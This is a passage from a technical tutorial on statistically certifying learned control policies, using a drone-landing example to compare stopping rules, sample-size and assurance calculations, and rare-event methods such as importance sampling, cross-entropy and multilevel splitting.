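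In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) apply the same theorem to classical intervals. They consider intervals that contain the observed pass rate and shrink as fast as possible for a fixed sample size, which includes the standard ones. For some values of p and small enough error levels, such an interval will exclude p at some check with probability 1. They say this invalidates the correctness proofs of several published model-checking algorithms, which reuse the full confidence level each time they recompute their intervals. They could not find a case where the existing programs consistently failed, because most use very wide intervals.

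### Fixing the number of episodes

The simplest way to keep the error rate at 5% for every p is to fix the number of episodes in advance and check once. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact confidence interval described earlier. The tester approves the policy if the interval's one-sided 95% lower limit is at or above p_req.

The limit is also the 5% point of a Beta(s, v+1) distribution. This is the uniform-prior posterior with one pass removed, so the method needs one more episode than a test based on that posterior, 59 instead of 58 if none fails.

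A short test rejects many good policies. A policy with p = 0.99 passes a 59-episode test that allows no failures only 55% of the time. It passes 76% of the time when the test has 93 episodes and allows one failure, and 96% of the time when the test has 181 episodes and allows four. The tester may stop early once the verdict can't change, for example after the second failure in a 93-episode test.

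The guarantee no longer holds if the tester computes the interval after every episode and approves the policy the first time it passes. Approval can then come at episode 59 or episode 93, and a policy exactly at the safety limit has a 7.5% chance of being approved by episode 100. The prior is therefore not the cause.

### Tools that use unsound intervals

Many statistical model checkers make this mistake. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, whatever that value is. Five of eight tools used a sound method to estimate probabilities from a fixed number of samples. Only two of ten did when the user specified the precision and the tool decided how many samples to take.

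Most of the unsound tools in the second group recompute an interval after every sample and stop when it is narrow enough. One of them, UPPAAL SMC, does this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are sound when the sample size is fixed in advance. Budde and colleagues explain that the interval's width is correlated with the observed pass rate. The interval is narrowest when the rate is close to 0 or 1, so stopping when it is narrow enough favours samples with extreme rates.

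They also measured the effect on 44 benchmark problems, although these involved average rewards instead of probabilities. A common method that repeatedly recomputes a normal approximation should have been right 95% of the time. It was right significantly less often than that on 16 of the problems, and only 72% of the time on the worst one.

They fix this by calculating the number of samples beforehand for the worst case, a true probability of one half. A 95% interval of half-width 0.01 then requires 9,701 samples with Clopper-Pearson and 18,445 with the Okamoto bound, a more conservative formula that the two sound tools use.

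### Wald's test and its indifference region

A tester who checks after every episode needs a test designed for repeated checking. But no test with a limited number of episodes can always reach a verdict and keep both error rates below 5% for every p. Policies with p = 0.9499 and p = 0.9501 behave almost identically, so a test that rejects the first 95% of the time will reject the second nearly as often.

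Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this with an indifference region, a range of p in which either verdict is acceptable. Younes and Simmons centred the region on the threshold. For a safety requirement, the whole region is better placed above p_req, because a centred region would make it acceptable to approve some policies that fall short. In the example, the region runs from 0.95 to 0.99.

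The test's ratio starts at 1. Here, each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. The tester approves the policy when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects the policy when the ratio falls to 1/20.

If p is 0.95, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

and for any lower p it is less than 1. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This result is Ville's inequality, and it limits false approvals to 5% for every p up to 0.95, however long the test runs. The same argument limits false rejections to 5% for every p from 0.99 upwards.

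The test approves after 73 episodes if none fail, and each failure adds about 40. If p is exactly 0.95 or 0.99, no test with the same error rates needs fewer episodes on average. Zuliani and colleagues point out that this no longer holds for p inside the indifference region, where the test may need far more episodes than a fixed-size test. They consider it an advantage that the Bayes factor test has no indifference region, but without one, its guarantee holds only on average.

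### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each episode, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever fails to contain p, so the tester can check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

One way to build something similar is to divide the 5% error allowance among planned checks. With two checks at 2.5% each, a policy could be approved after 72 clean episodes. For an unlimited series of checks, Kueffner and colleagues show that the intervals never shrink to zero if the checks are evenly spaced and each gets half the error allowance of the one before. Checks that get further apart, with an allowance that falls more slowly, do much better.

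Another construction needs no schedule. For each candidate value q, the tester compares how well q predicted the results with how well a forecaster who learned from the earlier episodes did. If the forecaster starts from the uniform prior, the ratio after s passes and v failures is

[s! v! / (s + v + 1)!] / [q^s × (1 − q)^v]

The tester drops q once this ratio exceeds 20. If q is the true value, the ratio stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping it. Dropping every value up to 0.95 takes 158 clean episodes, almost three times as many as the posterior test needs.

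Many of these extra episodes are needed because the test covers every possible q. A tester who cares only about 0.95 can compare that one value with a forecaster whose prior is uniform from 0.95 to 1. Approval then takes 88 clean episodes, and the false approval rate is still at most 5% for every p below 0.95. This ratio is a Bayes factor that places all the prior probability for "not met" at 0.95 instead of spreading it down to 0. That prior is similar to the worst-case prior in conservative Bayesian inference. Hendriksen and colleagues describe safe testing, a general method for finding priors that guarantee such a limit on false approvals.

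| Test of p ≥ 0.95 | Clean episodes to approve | Episodes to approve with one failure | Chance of approving a policy just below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior confidence, checked every episode | 58 | 92 | 7.8% by episode 100, 12.2% by 200 |
| Clopper-Pearson, number fixed in advance | 59 | 93 | At most 5%, with one check |
| Wald's test, 0.95 against 0.99 | 73 | 113 | At most 5%, with any number of checks |
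| Bayes factor against p = 0.95 | 88 | 134 | At most 5%, with any number of checks |
| Confidence sequence | 158 | 210 | At most 5%, with any number of checks |

Robotics researchers have started using tests of this kind for learned policies, mainly to compare policies with each other. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test that can stop early without losing its error guarantee. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies and warns that stopping trials adaptively without a correction inflates the false positive rate.

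### Which guarantee to use

A Bayesian can reply that the error rate for policies just below the 0.95 threshold should not be the main concern. Nobody knows that p is just below 0.95, and approving a policy with p = 0.949 does little more harm than approving one with p = 0.951. More dangerous policies are less likely to pass, and in the worked example a policy with p = 0.90 passes only 0.3% of the time. An error rate also doesn't give the probability that a particular drone meets the requirement.

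This is a good reply if the prior describes the policies that come up for testing. De Heide and Grünwald argue that people can fully rely on a prior under optional stopping only if it represents their real beliefs, to the point that they would accept bets based on it. Most people choose priors partly for convenience. Hendriksen and colleagues add that this matters little in exploratory work, but for decisions about health or money most researchers would want limits that hold for every parameter value.

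The uniform prior describes policies especially poorly when developers have trained them until they nearly pass. Suppose nine in ten of the submitted policies have p = 0.94 and the rest have p = 0.99. Of the policies that the worked example approves, 31% would violate the requirement, although each had a posterior confidence of at least 0.95. Even the 93-episode Clopper-Pearson test, which has a guaranteed error rate, would only reduce the problem. It would approve fewer of the violating policies, but they would still make up 21% of its approvals.

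The posterior is therefore the better basis for a decision when the prior is based on evidence about similar policies. A regulator who receives policies from many developers can't know that population and may not control when the developers stop testing, so a limit that holds for every p is more suitable. In a fast simulator, the tester can require both by approving only when the posterior confidence reaches c_req and the Bayes factor against p = p_req reaches 20. In the example, this requires 30 extra clean episodes.

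### Measuring a rule's error rates

A tester can measure the error rates of any stopping rule before running the policy. The rule uses only passes and failures, so simulated coin tosses can replace the drone's episodes.

1. Write down the whole rule, including the prior, the thresholds, the cap and any minimum number of episodes.
2. Choose a true p and toss a simulated coin that passes with that probability until the rule stops.
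3. Repeat this 100,000 times and record the shares of approvals, rejections and undecided results.
4. Do the same for other values of p, including p_req itself and the value that the developers expect the policy to have.

For the rules in this section, approval becomes more likely as p rises, so the false approval rate is highest at p_req. With 100,000 repetitions, the estimate of the 7.8% in the worked example would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true value. Budde and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions in their measurements and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each result.

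They also describe an exact calculation, in which a program tracks the probability of every combination of passes and failures that the test can reach without stopping first, then adds up the probabilities of those at which it approves. The worked example has only two combinations at which the test approves. A cap of 1,000 episodes gives about 500,000 combinations, which a computer can handle in seconds.

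If the false approval rate is too high, the tester can raise the threshold and recalculate the rate. In the worked example, with the threshold raised from 0.95 to 0.965, the test can approve a policy only after 65 clean episodes, because a policy with one failure would need 101 episodes. The chance of approving a policy with p just below 0.95 falls from 7.8% to 3.6%, but the chance of approving one with p = 0.99 also falls, from 79% to 52%.

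## How many episodes are needed

A stopping rule with low error rates is of little use if the tester cannot run enough episodes for a good policy to pass. The tester can easily calculate the shortest test that can end in approval, but a good policy often needs a test several times as long to have a good chance of passing.

### The shortest test that can approve a policy

Under the uniform prior, n clean episodes give a posterior confidence of 1 − p_req^(n+1). Approval therefore requires

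p_req^(n+1) ≤ 1 − c_req

The smallest n that satisfies this is the first whole number at or above

ln(1 − c_req) / ln(p_req) − 1

If p_req and c_req are both 0.95, this expression is 57.4, so the shortest passing test is 58 episodes with no failures. The table gives the count for other requirements.

| p_req | c_req = 0.95 | c_req = 0.99 | c_req = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 43 | 65 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 89 | 134 |
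| 0.99 | 298 | 458 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 2,994 | 4,602 | 6,904 |
| 0.9999 | 29,955 | 46,049 | 69,074 |

For strict requirements, the number of episodes needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate if c_req is 0.95, and 4.6 divided by that rate if c_req is 0.99. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold therefore requires ten times as many episodes. Raising c_req has a much smaller effect. Going from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts the permitted doubt by a factor of 50 but only multiplies the number of episodes by 2.3. A tester who is short of episodes therefore gains little by lowering c_req.

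The fleet that could tolerate ten failed landings a year had a p_req of 0.9995. At a c_req of 0.99, its shortest test has 9,208 landings, which would take up to 153 hours with a single real drone. All these counts assume the uniform prior. With the other priors considered earlier, the 298 in the table would range from 16 to 569.

If the number of episodes is fixed, the tester can solve the same formula for the strictest requirement that a clean run could support:

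p_req = (1 − c_req)^(1/(n+1))

With 200 episodes and a c_req of 0.95, the highest p_req a tester can verify is 0.985. A tester limited to 200 flights therefore cannot verify a p_req of 0.99, even if every flight succeeds.

### When some episodes fail

With failures, the posterior confidence comes from the Beta distribution, but a simple identity turns it into a sum that a spreadsheet can handle. After v failures in n episodes, the posterior probability that p is below p_req equals the chance that a policy with p exactly at p_req fails at most v times in n + 1 episodes:

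F(p_req) = Σ (j = 0 to v) C(n+1, j) × (1 − p_req)^j × p_req^(n+1−j)

Here C(n+1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail.

If s = n − v episodes passed, the posterior distribution of the pass probability is Beta(s+1, v+1). This is also the distribution of the (s + 1)th smallest of n + 1 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That number lies below p_req exactly when at most v of the n + 1 numbers lie above p_req. Each number lies above p_req with probability 1 − p_req, so the posterior probability that the policy's pass probability is below p_req equals the probability of at most v failures in n + 1 independent episodes that each fail with probability 1 − p_req.

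The tester approves when the sum is at most 1 − c_req. With one failure in 92 episodes and a p_req of 0.95, the sum is 0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 = 0.0085 + 0.0415, which is just under 0.05.

The Clopper-Pearson test uses the same sum with n in place of n + 1, so it needs exactly one more episode than the Bayesian test, regardless of the number of failures.

| Failures | p_req 0.95, c_req 0.95 | The same, by Clopper-Pearson | p_req 0.95, c_req 0.99 | p_req 0.99, c_req 0.95 |
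|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 59 | 89 | 298 |
| 1 | 92 | 93 | 129 | 472 |
| 2 | 123 | 124 | 164 | 627 |
| 3 | 152 | 153 | 197 | 772 |
| 4 | 180 | 181 | 228 | 912 |

The first failure adds 34 episodes to the test in the first column, and later ones add about 30 each.

Readers can also use a table like this to find errors in published results. Jiang and Yang report that one landing controller passed their test after 74 episodes. Their stated rule uses a uniform prior and sets both thresholds at 0.95, so a controller can pass after 58 episodes without a failure or after 92 episodes with one failure, but not after 74.

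GS and colleagues publish a similar table for a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence, using Clopper-Pearson. A policy needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. With the uniform prior, it would again need one episode fewer in each case. The table continues to 306 episodes with 10 failures and 2,275 with 100. The share of episodes that may fail rises from 1.3% with one failure to 4.4% with 100, so a longer test can approve policies with failure rates closer to the limit.

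They recommend using these counts adaptively, adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, instead of always running 10,000. This saves effort, but Clopper-Pearson does not account for the repeated checking. Suppose a tester stops after 45 episodes if there are no failures and otherwise continues to 77. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time then has a 14.5% chance of certification, although the stated confidence of 90% implies at most 10%.

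Testing a policy under several conditions also takes more episodes. GS and colleagues test each policy at nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise and want 90% confidence that all nine results are right. They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% error allowance equally among the combinations, so each gets 1.1%. This raises the shortest clean run from 45 episodes to 88 per combination, or 792 in total.

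### The chance that a good policy passes

Suppose the drone again has a p_req of 0.99 and a c_req of 0.95, and the tester plans 298 landings with no failure allowed. A policy with p = 0.995 fails half as often as the requirement permits, but its chance of completing all 298 landings without a failure is 0.995^298, or 22%. Even a policy with p = 0.999 passes only 74% of the time.

A longer test that allows some failures gives good policies a better chance of passing. The table assumes the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance and gives the verdict at the end.

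| Episodes | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if p = 0.995 | Chance of passing if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 472 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 627 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 772 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 912 | 4 | 52% | above 99% |
| About 2,550 | 17 | 90% | above 99% |

Allowing one failure is well worth the extra 174 episodes for a policy with p = 0.999. A policy with p = 0.995 needs a test more than eight times as long as the shortest one to have a 90% chance of passing.

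Adding episodes makes a good policy more likely to pass only if the number of failures allowed also rises. If the tester ran 471 episodes instead of 298 and still allowed no failures, the policy with p = 0.999 would pass only 62% of the time. The efficient test lengths are therefore the ones in the table, each of which is the shortest that allows a given number of failures.

### Policies close to the threshold

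When p is only slightly above p_req, a good approximation for the length of the test is

n ≈ [z_c × √(p_req(1 − p_req)) + z_b × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − p_req)²

where z_c is 1.645 for a c_req of 0.95 and z_b is 1.282 for a 90% chance of passing. Both come from the normal distribution. The observed pass rate varies by chance, and its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The margin between p and p_req has to cover about three of these standard deviations, which is why the count grows with the inverse square of the margin.

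| True p, with p_req = 0.95 | Margin | Episodes for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | About 320 |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | About 830 |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | About 3,700 |
| 0.955 | 0.005 | About 15,600 |

GS and colleagues tested a simulated car whose policy failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. They could not certify it against a maximum failure rate of 5% because the upper confidence limit was 5.1%. If the failure rate had stayed at 4.6%, certification would have taken about 15,500 episodes.

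Improving such a policy may take less work than continuing to test it. If retraining cut the drone's crash rate from 4% to 2%, the test would need about 320 episodes instead of about 3,700.

### Assurance

The tester does not know p, so it is not obvious which column or row of these tables applies. One solution is to average the chance of passing over the values that p might have. Statisticians call this average the assurance of a test, and they developed it for clinical trials. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, apply it to products that either work or fail when someone uses them. For a plan with n episodes and at most v failures,

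assurance = ∫ P(at most v failures in n episodes, given p) × d(p) dp

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and d is the design prior, which describes what the developers believe about p before the test.

Wilson and Farrow use a design prior to choose the length of the test and a separate analysis prior to turn its results into a posterior confidence. The design prior should express the developers' beliefs, because they pay for the test and bear the loss if their product fails it. The analysis prior can be neutral or sceptical, because the developers' optimism should not make approval easier.

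Suppose earlier drone policies from the same training process suggest that p is 0.999 with probability 60%, 0.995 with probability 30% and 0.98 with probability 10%. The assurance of the plan with 298 episodes and no failures is

0.6 × 0.742 + 0.3 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.51

Allowing one failure in 472 episodes raises the policy's probability of passing the test to 65%, four in 912 to 75%, and 17 in about 2,550 to 87%. Longer tests bring this probability closer to 90%, the prior probability that the policy meets the requirement, but cannot raise it above that.

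This example also shows why the tester should not use the same prior for planning and analysis. If the uniform prior were the design prior, the assurance of the 298-episode plan would be 1/299, or 0.3%. The uniform prior only makes the test more demanding when used for analysis, but it poorly predicts the performance of a policy that developers have trained until it works.

Wilson and Farrow's example is an emergency diesel generator in a nuclear power plant. The generator should start at least 96% of the time, and their design prior gave it an 80% probability of meeting this target. A classical test needed 227 trials for an assurance of 50%, and a Bayesian test with a sceptical analysis prior needed 279. With 100,000 trials, the assurance was only 79.4%.

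They then updated the design prior with records from 63 similar generators, most of which had failed in less than 3% of their trials. For the same 50% assurance, the classical test now needed only 74 trials and the sceptical test 141. The records showed that the generator was probably better than the first design prior had suggested, so a shorter test was more likely to succeed, even though the criteria for passing had not changed. A drone developer could use a log of earlier policies' performance in the same way.

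### Choosing a length for estimation

Sometimes the tester wants to estimate p to a given precision instead of reaching a verdict. The tester then has to choose n before knowing how long the credible interval will be, because its length depends on the results. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) defines three standard criteria for this choice. The averages in these criteria are taken over the results that the prior predicts.

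| Criterion | What the tester fixes | What n must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | The interval's length | On average, the interval contains enough of the posterior probability |
| Average length | The posterior probability inside the interval | On average, the interval is short enough |
| Worst outcome | Both | Both targets hold for every possible set of results |

Suppose the tester wants a 95% interval no longer than 0.02. In a large test, the length is about 3.92 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is greatest when half the episodes pass. The worst-outcome criterion therefore requires about 9,600 episodes. For the average-length criterion with a uniform prior, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is π/8, or about 0.393, which gives

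n ≈ (3.92 × 0.393 / 0.02)² ≈ 5,900

The prior also greatly affects the number of episodes needed. With a Beta(20, 1) prior, whose mean is about 0.95, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is about 0.19 and the number falls to roughly 1,350.

Intervals can meet the length target on average and still often exceed it. With 5,900 episodes, the interval is longer than 0.02 whenever p is between about 0.19 and 0.81, and the uniform prior gives this range a probability of 62%. Martin and Elster (2019), in *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination*, study a similar problem with the posterior variance, another measure of precision. When they accounted for its spread as well as its average, the sample size increased and tests met the precision target much more often. Another compromise, the modified worst-outcome criterion, requires both targets to hold only for a set of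 results that together have a high probability.

*Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2008) compares these criteria for pass-or-fail data, adds versions that use the median, and derives closed formulas for some of the sample sizes. Joseph's *bhpd1* describes an older program that calculates sample sizes for such data by three Bayesian methods.

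The statistician Dennis Lindley objected in 1997 that these criteria were not fully Bayesian, because they set targets for an interval instead of weighing the value of information against the cost of collecting it. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* defends them on practical grounds, since experts find it easier to specify an interval's length and coverage than a utility function. Engineers may be able to estimate the losses in a safety test, so Lindley's approach can at least set an upper limit on the budget there.

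### Bayesian estimation against the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound

A tester who wants to avoid a prior can use the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which is also known as the Okamoto bound for pass-or-fail data. To estimate p within δ on either side with confidence c, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2δ²)

For δ = 0.01 and c = 0.99, this is 26,492 episodes. Zuliani and colleagues compare their Bayesian estimation procedure with 23,026, which comes from the one-sided bound. That bound has 1 in place of 2 inside the logarithm and limits the chance of an error in only one direction. Their credible interval has two sides, so 26,492 is the fairer comparison.

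| True p | Average episodes, Bayesian procedure | Two-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 230 | 26,492 |
| 0.999 | 258 | 26,492 |
| 0.99 | 660 | 26,492 |
| 0.5 | 16,582 | 26,492 |

The Bayesian averages come from 100 simulated runs for each value of p. The bound is more than 100 times the Bayesian average when p is 0.9999 and 1.6 times the average when p is 0.5.

The bound is the same for every p because it guarantees coverage even for the worst-case p, a guarantee the Bayesian procedure does not give.

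Part of the saving comes from avoiding the Okamoto bound, not from using Bayesian statistics. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs the most episodes when the pass rate is one half. Even then, it needs only about 16,700 for the precision in the table, which is close to the Bayesian average at p = 0.5. Budde and colleagues therefore advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities at all.

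Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method that keeps the guarantee but needs fewer episodes when p is far from one half. The tester uses part of the error allowance to find a rough interval for p, then calculates the length of the second step from the value in that interval closest to one half. Suppose 20 of the drone's first 1,000 landings fail. If the rough interval uses half of a 1% error allowance, it extends down to about 0.964, and the second step needs roughly 2,800 landings. The total is about 3,800, less than a quarter of the 16,700.

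Narrowing the interval usually takes more episodes than raising its coverage. At p = 0.99, Zuliani and colleagues needed 140 episodes on average for a half-width of 0.05 with a coverage of 0.99999, and 660 for a half-width of 0.01 with a coverage of only 0.99.

For strict safety requirements, estimating p to a fixed precision can take far more episodes than testing the requirement directly. To show that p is at least 0.999, an interval must be no wider than 0.001. At 99% confidence, the bound requires about 10.6 million episodes for that precision. The shortest test of the same requirement uses 4,602 episodes.

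### Setting a budget and a cap

The tester can combine these calculations into a budget before running the first test episode.

1. Calculate the clean-run count for p_req and c_req. If it exceeds the number of episodes available, change the claim or find more episodes.
2. Use development runs and earlier policies to write down a design prior. Keep the development runs out of the test.
3. Calculate the assurance of several plans, each with a number of episodes and a number of allowed failures. Choose the shortest one whose assurance is acceptable, and make its length the cap.
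4. Decide when to check the results. To check after every episode, calculate the false approval rate of the whole rule at p_req and raise the approval threshold if that rate is too high.
5. Stop as soon as there are too many failures for the policy to pass by the cap.
6. Write down what will happen if the test reaches the cap without an approval.

For the drone with a p_req of 0.99, the tester might choose 912 landings with up to four failures, which has an assurance of 75%. The test ends at the fifth failure. A policy with p = 0.9 would fail five times within 50 landings on average, so a generous cap adds few landings when the policy is bad. Step 4 comes before the test because approving the policy the first time its posterior confidence reached 0.95 would raise the false approval rate at p = 0.99 from 5% to about 12%.

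Running many episodes at once can bias a test that may stop early. A crash often ends an episode sooner than a safe landing does, so failures tend to arrive first. The tester should record the results in the order the episodes started.

Lindley's approach limits how much testing is worth paying for. In the earlier example, a false approval cost $990,000, a false rejection cost $10,000, and p_req was 0.95. After 89 clean landings, the posterior probability that the policy's success rate is below p_req is 0.95^90, or 0.0099, so approving the policy has an expected loss of about $9,800. Further testing can't save more than that, even if it removes all doubt. The limit is therefore about 196 more real flights at $50 each, or about 980,000 simulated landings at one cent each.

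When the test reaches the cap without a verdict, the tester can use the current posterior as a new design prior to calculate whether an extension is likely to help. Jiang and Yang capped their tests at 100 episodes, which left two controllers undecided. One had a posterior confidence of 0.57, which corresponds to 96 passes and 4 failures. Approval with four failures requires 180 episodes in total, so this controller would have to pass all of the next 80, which has a 5% chance under the posterior. A much longer extension could allow more failures, but if p is 0.96, it would take thousands of episodes to have a good chance of approval. Retraining is probably the better choice for such a policy, unless episodes take almost no resources to run.

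An extension also gives a bad policy another chance to be approved. Suppose the drone's test plan allows at most one failure in 472 episodes, and the tester sees two. Continuing to 627 episodes and approving the policy if there are no more failures raises the false approval rate at p = 0.99 from 5.0% to 7.1%. A tester who has promised a 5% false approval rate must therefore include the extension in the original plan.

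If extending the test is not worthwhile, the tester can report the strongest claim the results support. Two failures in 472 episodes do not support a p_req of 0.99 at 95% confidence, but they support about 0.987. This figure helps the developers, but it does not justify approving the policy, because the tolerable harm that determined p_req has not changed.

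## When failures must be too rare to sample directly

If the drone is allowed to fail at most once in a million landings and c_req is 0.95, the clean-run formula gives a shortest test of about 3 million landings without a failure. At one minute per landing, a single drone would have to fly nonstop for almost six years. A simulator that takes ten seconds per landing would need nearly a year.

Estimating such a small failure rate takes even more episodes. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), the relative error after n ordinary episodes is about 1/√(nθ), where θ is the failure probability. To measure a rate of one in a million to within about 10%, the tester needs about 100 million episodes.

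### What a thousand episodes miss

*VESPA* describes a rare failure in a learned policy, a decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart and earned a nearly perfect average score. The researchers simulated the tree from 100 million random starting states, and it broke the safety rule within 200 steps from 12 of them. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a start. The same kind of search found failures in 20 of the 21 trees trained the same way.

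Whether the 12 failures matter depends on the requirement. They show the policy is imperfect, but they also put its failure rate below 2 in 10 million with 95% confidence, so it easily meets a limit of one in a million. A thousand clean episodes could not have supported either conclusion, and under the uniform prior they give only 0.1% posterior confidence that the policy meets that limit.

The cart and pole are so simple that the tester can simulate 100 million episodes. With a slower simulator, the tester has to search for failures in a more targeted way.

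### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes falsification, which means finding any input that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. For falsification, the tester can choose episodes in any way, because a single failure disproves the claim that the policy never fails. For example, an optimiser could search for the wind that tilts the drone most.

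Failures found by such a search cannot be counted in the Beta posterior, because the formula assumes that the episodes come from the operating distribution. If an optimiser crashes the drone in 500 of 1,000 attempts, the failure rate in real use could still be one in a million or one in ten. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026).

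To estimate the probability of failure from targeted episodes, the tester has to know how much more often each episode occurs in testing than in real use.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses that information to correct the result. It works as follows.

1. Choose a proposal, which is a distribution that produces dangerous episodes more often than the operating distribution does.
2. Draw N sets of starting conditions and disturbances from the proposal, and run the policy on each.
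3. Give each episode x a weight w(x), its probability density under the operating distribution divided by its density under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by N.

As a formula, with f(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass,

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ w(x_i) × f(x_i)

If the proposal distribution draws an episode ten times as often as it would actually occur, that episode counts as only a tenth of one. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, as long as the proposal can produce every kind of failure.

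Suppose severe gusts occur in one landing in 10,000, the drone crashes in 1% of those landings, and it never crashes otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The tester uses a proposal with severe gusts in half of the landings, so each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 test landings, about 5,000 have severe gusts and about 50 of those end in a crash. The estimate is

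50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

with a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would take about 50 million landings to match that precision.

A poor proposal can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever low sun blinds its camera, which happens in one landing in 100,000, always without severe gusts. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. But the proposal draws these landings half as often as they occur in real use, so 10,000 test landings have a 95% chance of including none. If they include none, the estimate stays near one in a million, 11 times too low, and the standard error does not reveal the problem. If one does appear, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million, 18 times too high.

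*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* raises the same concern about learned proposals, since someone has to certify that they cover the rare failures. It instead keeps the operating distribution and uses the learned model only to subtract predictable noise from the estimate, so a bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

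Dietrich and colleagues reduce the danger with a defensive mixture. They draw a share α of the episodes from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which limits how far one unexpected failure can move the estimate. The gust proposal is almost exactly such a mixture, with α = 0.5 and a largest weight of 2. The test can still miss an unexpected failure, as the blinded camera shows.

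### Choosing the proposal with cross-entropy

The best proposal would draw only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one episode would be enough to measure it. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, but the cross-entropy method approximates the proposal in stages. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes the usual version, which needs a score for how close each episode came to failure.

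1. Choose a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, such as the average wind speed, and start from the operating distribution.
2. Draw a batch of episodes and score them, for example by the drone's largest tilt.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst episodes pass, such as the worst 10%. If this threshold is beyond the real failure limit, use the real limit.
4. Refit the parameters to the episodes past the threshold, with each episode weighted by w(x).
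5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the real limit.
6. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

In step 4, the new parameters maximise the sum of w(x) × ln q(x) over the selected episodes, where q is the density of the new proposal. This brings the proposal as close to the ideal one for the current threshold as its family allows. If the proposal is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, the new mean is the weighted average of the selected episodes.

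Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution and the drone crashes when a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million landings. With large batches and a 10% cut, the mean of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and then 4.95 standard deviations. About 58% of landings sampled from the last proposal end in a crash. A final batch of about 540 landings estimates the crash probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million landings for the same precision.

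Zuliani, Baier and Clarke used the cross-entropy method for statistical model checking of Simulink models like the fuel controller (*Rare-Event Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, 2012). Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards showed that a short list of parameters can define the proposal, so the tester does not have to adjust every transition between states separately (*Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, 2012). They report that this can make simulation more efficient by many orders of magnitude. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied the method to self-driving cars, where so many quantities vary that each refit requires solving an optimisation problem.

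Real policies can fail in several unrelated ways, which makes the method less reliable than the gust example suggests. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, warn that the usual proposals are light-tailed, meaning they rarely produce extreme values. The method then converges slowly for very rare failures and can become unstable when there are several separate failure regions. They add a heavy-tailed component, which searches more widely, and gradually reduce its share as the proposal improves. They also start with about 20 components and let the algorithm remove unneeded ones, so users don't have to guess the number of failure regions in advance.

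### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a series of more common ones without changing how often disturbances occur. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version with fixed levels.

1. Choose a score that rises as an episode approaches failure, and a series of levels that ends at failure itself.
2. Start M runs from the operating distribution. When a run reaches the first level, save the complete state of the simulator.
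3. Start M new runs from copies of the saved states, with new random disturbances, and save the state of each run that reaches the next level.
4. Repeat until the last level.
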